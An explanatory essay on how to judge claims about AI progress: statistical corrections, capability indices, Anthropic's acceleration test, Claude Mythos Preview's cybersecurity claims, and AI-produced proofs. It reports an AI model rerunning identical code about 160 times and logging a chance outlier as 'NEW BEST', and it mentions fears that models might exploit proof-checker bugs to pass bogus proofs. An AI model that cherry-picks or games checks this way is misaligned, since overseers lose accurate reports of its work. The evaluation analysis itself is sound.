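Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests comparing a new model with an equally good older one. In each test, the new model has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, so the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company announces only a test that showed a gain, it will be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist, even if it calculated that test's result correctly.

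The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a 0.25% standard, which requires a z above 3.0, and the gain in the example no longer qualifies. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, because their errors tend to occur together. Rankings need a correction too, because ranking six models involves 15 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

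That correction requires knowing how many tests the developer ran. The developer can avoid the problem by naming its main test in advance or by publishing every result.

AI models can pick favourable results as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". By the model's own estimate, that run was about two standard deviations from the usual time, and 160 attempts would produce three or four such runs by chance. As models do more of the testing at AI companies, auditors will need the full log of runs, not just the best result.

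### When the scoring makes a gain look sudden

A gain can be real and still look more abrupt than it was. In 2022, Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that they called *emergent*, because small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that the scoring method had created many of these leaps.

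Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of such tasks. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Raising the reliability of each step by less than a fifth therefore raises the score more than fivefold. The Stanford group found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping.

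Later work found that scoring explains only part of the effect. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt attributed other sudden gains to training, because the gains gradually disappeared as they gave models more practice on the kind of task in the test. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task can bring out an ability in models that otherwise seem to lack it, and used this to predict when larger models would acquire it.

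A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score isn't enough on its own to show that progress has sped up, so an evaluator who sees one can ask for a score with partial credit and for earlier models' results after the same practice. The rise can still be harmful even if the underlying progress is smooth. An attack on a computer either works or fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to a defender.

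### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To say that a gain exceeds the trend, someone first needs a trend that lasts longer than a single test. Early models all fail a hard test and later models all pass an easy one, so each test covers only a short stretch of history. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a test is:

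expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer fits all the values together so that the formula's predictions match the published scores as closely as possible. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

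The same gain in capability raises scores more on a test with a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A developer that announced only the ARC-AGI result could therefore report a gain of 47 points instead of 20 for the same progress.

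The index assumes that one number can describe a model, but developers specialise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software tests than their overall scores suggest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored highest overall at 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162, but Fable 5.1 led on software by 167 to 164. An index with more software tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

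The formula also determines what a point means, much as with IQ, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of the index still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees.

### Converting a gain into months

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year. At the newer rate, Astra's four-point lead over Sol equals about 3.4 months of progress. OpenAI released the two models eight weeks apart, so the gain looks nearly twice as fast as that rate.

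Most of that impression comes from comparing Astra with Sol, which was about two points below the trend for the best models when it came out in July. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of 165.3 for September 3, the day Astra launched, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166. On this index, the model that OpenAI's president called a "generational leap" is almost exactly on the earlier trend. The 0.7-point difference means little, since Sol's own score moved by about a point between when the trend was calculated and when Lee made the comparison.

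A practical test for a capability jump is whether a model scores above the trend's prediction interval. Astra would have needed a score above 170.8, or almost five months of progress beyond the trend line. The interval is wide because the trend is based on 13 models. The test measures only general ability, so a model that is on trend overall may still have jumped in one field.

A claim stated in months should also include the trend used to calculate it. At the older rate of 6 points a year, Astra's four points would count as eight months.

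### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

A model above the trend line may be a single lucky step, or the line itself may have become steeper. Anthropic tried to find out which was true of Claude Mythos Preview, partly because its safety rules treat a doubling of the pace of progress by AI as a danger threshold. Anthropic proceeded as follows:

1. It built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal.
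2. It took the best score of each Claude model and kept only models that had set a new company record.
3. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.
4. It did this at three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.
5. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, to put error bars on the scores.
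6. It repeated the analysis without certain groups of tests and models. It also ran a walk-forward check, which recalculates the index at each past release with only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break on its launch day.

An example shows why the ratios differ so much. Suppose a company's models gain one point a month and score 12, 18 and 20 in months 12, 18 and 20. In month 22 a new model scores 28 instead of the expected 22.

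| Breakpoint | Rise to the new model | Points per month | Ratio to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 16 points in 10 months | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Month 18 | 10 points in 4 months | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Month 20 | 8 points in 2 months | 4 | 4 |

All three ratios describe the same six extra points. The later the breakpoint, the more the second line depends on the new model. None of the ratios can show whether the next model will continue at the faster pace.

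Anthropic reported that most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which gave the model's score wide error bars, and that few tests and models connected the internal data to the public data. It was most uncertain about the selection of tests, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. The error bars may also be too narrow. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsets vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of tests would, and Anthropic describes no adjustment for this.

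The method can also raise false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if such a test caught every real acceleration, it would raise an alarm only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as often when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. Anthropic's false-alarm rate may differ, because it chose its breakpoints instead of letting a computer find them. An alarm is still a good reason to investigate further before announcing an acceleration.

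### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress and gave four reasons. The most direct was that the people responsible for the gains it could identify had no significant help from AI, which it confirmed by interviewing them. It could not publish the details because the research was secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The public therefore has to rely on researchers' accounts of their own work, as relayed by their employer.

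Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is retrospective, since any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. This is true, but it limits what the test can show and does not make the conclusion more likely. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in later models.

The third reason was that progress speeds up less than the work itself, because research also needs computing power. Staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain in productivity were about ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. Both estimates put the speedup below a doubling, but Greenblatt's is much closer to it.

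Anthropic employees claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, but the contributions turned out to be smaller or different when the company investigated. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Todd, who is outside the company, reached a similar overall view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judging that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

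### Outside criticism and later models

The main outside criticism was about which trend to use. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale. Naam concluded that the model broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend for all companies, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

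Epoch AI's later figures fit Naam's account. Opus 4.5 was about four points below the trend for the best models from any company, and Opus 4.6 was two points below it. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was half a point above. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, Anthropic gained 7.5 points in four months, while the trend rose by 4.8. Anthropic's progress did accelerate, but the change for the field was much smaller. The result also depends on the choice of tests. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

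Another check is to remove one model at a time and see how much the trend changes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not tell whether a new trend had begun.

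Later models offer the best test of whether a jump was a one-off gain or the start of a faster pace. In the invented example, a one-off gain would put a model in month 26 at 32 points, while the faster pace of four points a month would put it at 44. Anthropic's results so far look more like a one-off gain. In April, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points, or about five months of progress, above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year. It put Opus 4.7 only one point above the line. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview, as if the line had moved up once and kept its slope. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, called it "roughly on-trend".

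In July, Opus 5 became the first model in Anthropic's Opus series to score above the old trend line. Its score of 162.1 was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the result as a further acceleration.

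## The cybersecurity claims for Claude Mythos Preview, worked through

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it kept the model off general sale because it could be used to attack other people's software. A programme called Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source projects early access, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could fix their code first.

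The announcement, as Epoch AI quotes it, says the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". The skills are finding a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and writing an *exploit*, a working attack based on the flaw. They need to be judged separately because earlier models were much better at the first. In March, Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

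Rewritten with a "than", the announcement makes two claims:

1. Mythos Preview turns flaws into working exploits more often than any earlier model.
2. It finds more real flaws than any earlier model for the same money.

Anthropic didn't write "for the same money", but the second claim is too weak without that condition, since anyone can find more flaws by searching longer. The models to compare Mythos Preview with are Opus 4.6 and the strongest rival, which by May was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Evaluating the decision to withhold Mythos Preview also requires a comparison with the cheap open models that a criminal could download.

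### Anthropic's tests of exploit writing

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts. The gap is too large to be luck, and Opus 4.6 is the right baseline for a claim of improvement.

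According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points, and succeeded in 181 of them (72%). But almost every success used the same two bugs, wherever the model had started. The successes therefore amount to far fewer than 181 independent pieces of evidence, just as MGSM's 250 questions, each translated into ten languages, don't amount to 2,500 independent questions.

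Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card's cybersecurity chapter, gives the scores from its charts:

| | All bugs available | Two favourite bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full success | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full or partial success | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, full or partial success | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (a smaller Anthropic model), full or partial success | 4.4% | 12.0% |

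Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That gap looks much smaller than 181 against two, though both comparisons describe the same ability. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so a model that reliably picks out the two best bugs is dangerous even if it struggles with the rest. The smaller numbers are the right ones for judging how many different flaws the model can exploit.

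The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when part of the browser fails. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview broke through such barriers elsewhere. But they could describe few of the flaws it had found, because more than 99% had not yet been fixed. For some of the rest, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments, which can later prove that it had the findings in April.

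A less famous test in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, where level five means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level three, and none at higher levels. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels three and four, and ten at level five.

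Ten takeovers is a small number, but they were in ten separate programs, and each model had one run per entry point. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to achieve each takeover, Mythos Preview would achieve all ten only about once in 1,000 times. The results also separate the two skills fairly well. Basic crashes, which mostly reflect finding flaws, a little more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten.

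Anthropic also reported failures. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no attack that worked from a remote computer. In an outside test, the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Reporting these failures counts in Anthropic's favour, but on April 7 the evidence for a leap still came mainly from the company's tests of its own models.

### Three successes against none

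The UK's AISI soon published results for an early version of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs. The next best model, Opus 4.6, did not finish it in any of its ten runs.

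With so few runs, luck could produce that result. Suppose the two models were equally good, so that any three of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 1,140 ways to pick three runs out of 20, and in 120 of them (10.5%) all three are Mythos Preview runs. The chance that all three are Opus 4.6 runs is the same, so equal models would produce a split this lopsided 21% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its p-value of about 0.21 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

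AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. These averages include failed runs, but Mythos Preview's three complete runs raise its average considerably, accounting for 96 of the 220 steps across its ten runs. The other seven averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6's overall average. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 28 steps in its best run.

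These figures imply a minimum variation between runs. At that minimum, a standard comparison of the two averages gives p ≈ 0.03. If the remaining runs also varied by about five steps, p rises to about 0.08. The averages therefore strengthen the evidence from weak to suggestive, and having all 20 results would allow a proper test.

The simulation was also easier than many real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Attacking a network also takes planning and navigation, so the result is only partial evidence about exploit writing.

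In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten runs. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Opus 4.6 had never finished the first attack, so an outside body had now found a gain over the older model that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01).

GPT-5.5, however, finished the first attack in three of ten runs, compared with six for Mythos Preview (p ≈ 0.37 for the difference). *How good is Mythos?* also reports that Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token. If both models use similar numbers of tokens, an attacker could make four attempts with GPT-5.5 for the price of one with Mythos Preview. If those attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 60% for the single Mythos Preview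 attempt. A lead at equal token budgets may therefore disappear at equal cost.

### Two estimates of the lead over the trend

*How good is Mythos?* pooled the cybersecurity tests available in early May and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 ahead by 1.36 months. The upper end of its range for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months. Epoch AI's estimate, published on June 11, was seven months, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, so the two ranges don't overlap.

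The assessments differed partly because they covered different versions of the model. AISI ran its April tests on an early version, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. The companies in Project Glasswing received a stronger one. Some of the sceptics were therefore right about the version they were discussing, but the version whose release Anthropic had restricted was the stronger one.

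The choice of tests mattered too. *How good is Mythos?* relied heavily on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on it by only 83.1% to 81.8%, and Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. AISI's shorter tasks had a similar problem, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt. Two harder tests of exploit writing appeared in May. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses 898 real flaws, and *ExploitBench* (2026) gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit.

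Mythos Preview clearly outscores two other models on ExploitBench. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) quotes scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a later public model from Anthropic. The figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from OpenAI.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a test that Anthropic built, so the estimate isn't wholly independent of the company. The estimate's interval is wide and overlaps with GPT-5.5's, which runs from one to five months, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend.

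By June 11, the evidence therefore supported the half of Anthropic's claim that concerned exploits. In April, Anthropic's own tests showed a large gain over Opus 4.6, and AISI's results also suggested a gain but didn't rule out luck. AISI's May results confirmed an improvement over the older model, and Epoch AI's analysis then compared it with the trend for the whole field. A regulator deciding whether to restrict access had no reason to wait that long. If a 5% chance of danger justifies acting, the ten takeovers were enough evidence on the first day.

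### A long list of flaws without a comparator

For the second skill, Anthropic's main evidence was the flaws the model had found. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and thousands of others that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Nobody had known about these flaws before, which rules out contamination.

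But the list doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort. The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic could have spent the same sum on Opus 4.6 and published both counts. Instead, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had already found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked", and that Mythos Preview finds more flaws and more severe ones. Their account is evidence of an improvement, but not clearly of a capability jump.

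Anthropic later published crash rates on its open-source test that Epoch AI considers the closest thing to a measure of discovery. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. That is a solid gain over a strong model, though the test also rewards exploit writing.

### What small models found when someone showed them where to look

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, which sells a competing AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the relevant code for what AISLE calls the announcement's flagship flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight recovered the whole explanation of the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

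Comparing Mythos Preview with small models is a fair way to assess the decision to withhold it, but the test conditions were far from equal. Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files to find the FreeBSD flaw, while Fort gave the small models the faulty function and told them how the program used it. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the small models could do alone, but argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search for them.

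A reader then asked whether the models would still report the flaw after it was fixed. Fort ran six of them three times each on the corrected code, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that no longer existed. Only one model was right in all three runs. Fort deserves some credit for publishing this result two days after the announcement, although it weakened the case.

The false alarms make the eight detections much weaker evidence. The six models reported a flaw in every run on the faulty code and in two-thirds of the runs on the corrected code, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a reviewer initially gives a function a 1% chance of being faulty, an alarm raises that to about 1.5%. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that looks almost identical to a known flaw, so the ratio may be higher in a real search, though Fort's experiment can't show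 by how much.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the search somewhat more realistic by giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw. Each model had eight runs, and none produced a fully correct answer. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 was partly right twice, and Opus 4.6 named the right function seven times, but only after naming a wrong one. When Semgrep showed them just the function, both models recognised the nature of the flaw in all eight runs. Much of AISLE's success therefore seems to come from isolating the code.

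Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, and it admits that it welcomed its most practical finding, that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. Eight runs is a small sample, since a model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each run would miss it in all eight 43% of the time.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) of University College London tested whether three models could rediscover six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. They gave each model the right file and three attempts at each flaw, and counted six successes in 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, including all three of its attempts at the FreeBSD flaw. The paper's "Claude Opus 4.7" results need to be set aside, because the model identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

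The FreeBSD flaw looks like one of the easiest on Anthropic's list, so AISLE's result is weak evidence about the others. A better scaffold can help a cheap model find some of them. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a scaffold that let the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro find a flaw first reported by Mythos Preview, for $1.39. However, this was only one flaw, and people already knew it was there.

None of these testers ran Mythos Preview. Their experiments can show that a task is easy or hard for other models, but measuring Mythos Preview's lead over them would require running it under the same conditions.

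### Firefox, curl and the surge in reported flaws

Through Project Glasswing, people used the model on their own software. In April, Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. In February, Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find 22 in two weeks. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the official security notice credited Claude with only three individually listed flaws. These counts may follow different rules, which a reader would need to know before comparing 271 with 22.

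The model wasn't the only thing that changed in those two months. PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* attributes the rise to better models and to Mozilla's much better techniques for running them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" with part of the work. The simplest ablation, running Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's new system, is missing.

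The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program installed more than 20 billion times, had the opposite experience. In May, they received a Mythos Preview report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, they judged only one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing".

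The comparison with earlier tools is unfair to Mythos Preview because those tools had searched curl first. Their findings had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year, so the easy flaws were gone. But many others remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had discovered after Mythos reported only one. Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October.

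In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. Within days, AISLE had discovered six more flaws, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE stands to gain from this account, and the version of Mythos is unclear. Even so, curl is good evidence that code can still have flaws when Mythos reports none. It is weaker evidence about the model's limits, because someone outside the project ran the May scan, and Stenberg didn't know how much computing it had used.

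Data from many companies don't depend on a single program. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen, with free credits from Anthropic and a similar programme from OpenAI. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that its advantage over them on a fixed budget was unclear.

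Mosk's study, published in November, adds a comparison group. Companies with early access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's rules exclude. The flaws were no less serious than before, and repairs took no longer. The comparison makes it hard to attribute the surge to AI tools that were improving for everybody. But the companies with early access received a better model, free credits and a reason to hurry, and the study measures the combined effect of all three.

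Anthropic has therefore not yet given enough evidence for the part of its claim about discovering vulnerabilities. There is better support for a narrower claim by Epoch AI, which thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging which flaws matter, saving the people who check its reports a lot of time. The 89% agreement on severity fits this view, but the curl result does not, because only one of the five reported vulnerabilities was real.

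The later discoveries in curl would make a good test of the wider claim. Testers could take the version from early May and use the vulnerabilities since confirmed in it as an answer key. They could give Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and a cheap open model the same budget, each with a scaffold that suits it, and count the flaws each one finds and the hours reviewers spend on false alarms. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which report, and every model's training data would have to end before the answers became public.

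## Claims that an AI produced a new result

The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was easy to accept as a discovery, because anyone could inspect the faulty code and nobody had reported it before. It is harder to judge an announcement that a model has solved an open problem in mathematics or science, which combines three claims:

1. *The result is correct.* In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can settle this. In an experimental science, an independent laboratory has to repeat the experiment.
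2. *The result is new.* Someone has to search the literature and ask specialists about unpublished work.
3. *The model produced it.* This takes a complete log of what people supplied, including hints, failed attempts and the choice of problem.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A successful check leaves almost no doubt about the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the announcement.

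Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but also allow zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false, and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement can then pass Lean's check.

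In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered more than that, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

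The same problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and these established that the result is correct.

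The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had the most thorough check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
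2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth ground matters because the checking software can have bugs. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows Lean accepting a bogus proof only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people feared that a model asked for a hard proof would exploit a bug instead of proving the result. Breitner has seen no model do so unless someone asked it to. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was written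 by Breitner and comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result.

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by computer and published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 unproved steps. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on the guide, but people need to understand the proof's ideas to decide which of them are new.

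### Whether anyone had done it before

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom had marked problems "open" when he personally didn't know the answer, and GPT-5 had found answers that other mathematicians had already published.

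The answers were correct, so the claim passed the first test, but it failed the second. GPT-5 had shown that it could find obscure papers, which is useful to mathematicians but is a different ability from solving the problems. OpenAI could easily have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant. The mistake is weak evidence about what later models can do. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model found a clever solution to a problem Erdős posed in 1946.

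Sometimes only part of an achievement is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the model followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof. Only the computer-checked version was new, and it completed a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. The result is strong evidence that the model can turn known mathematics into code, but much weaker evidence that it can find new proofs.

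OpenAI's best-known result also built on earlier work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the main remaining hurdle was finding a similar construction with a smooth force. If the baseline is the closest earlier work,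 as it is in patent law, the AI's advance is smaller than "solved a 90-year-old problem" suggests, though nobody had managed that step before.

When a claimed result doesn't properly credit earlier work, readers may be unable to tell how much the AI added. This happened with OpenAI's Yang–Mills construction, which Douglas and colleagues found did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. The omission was also unfair to the people who did that work.

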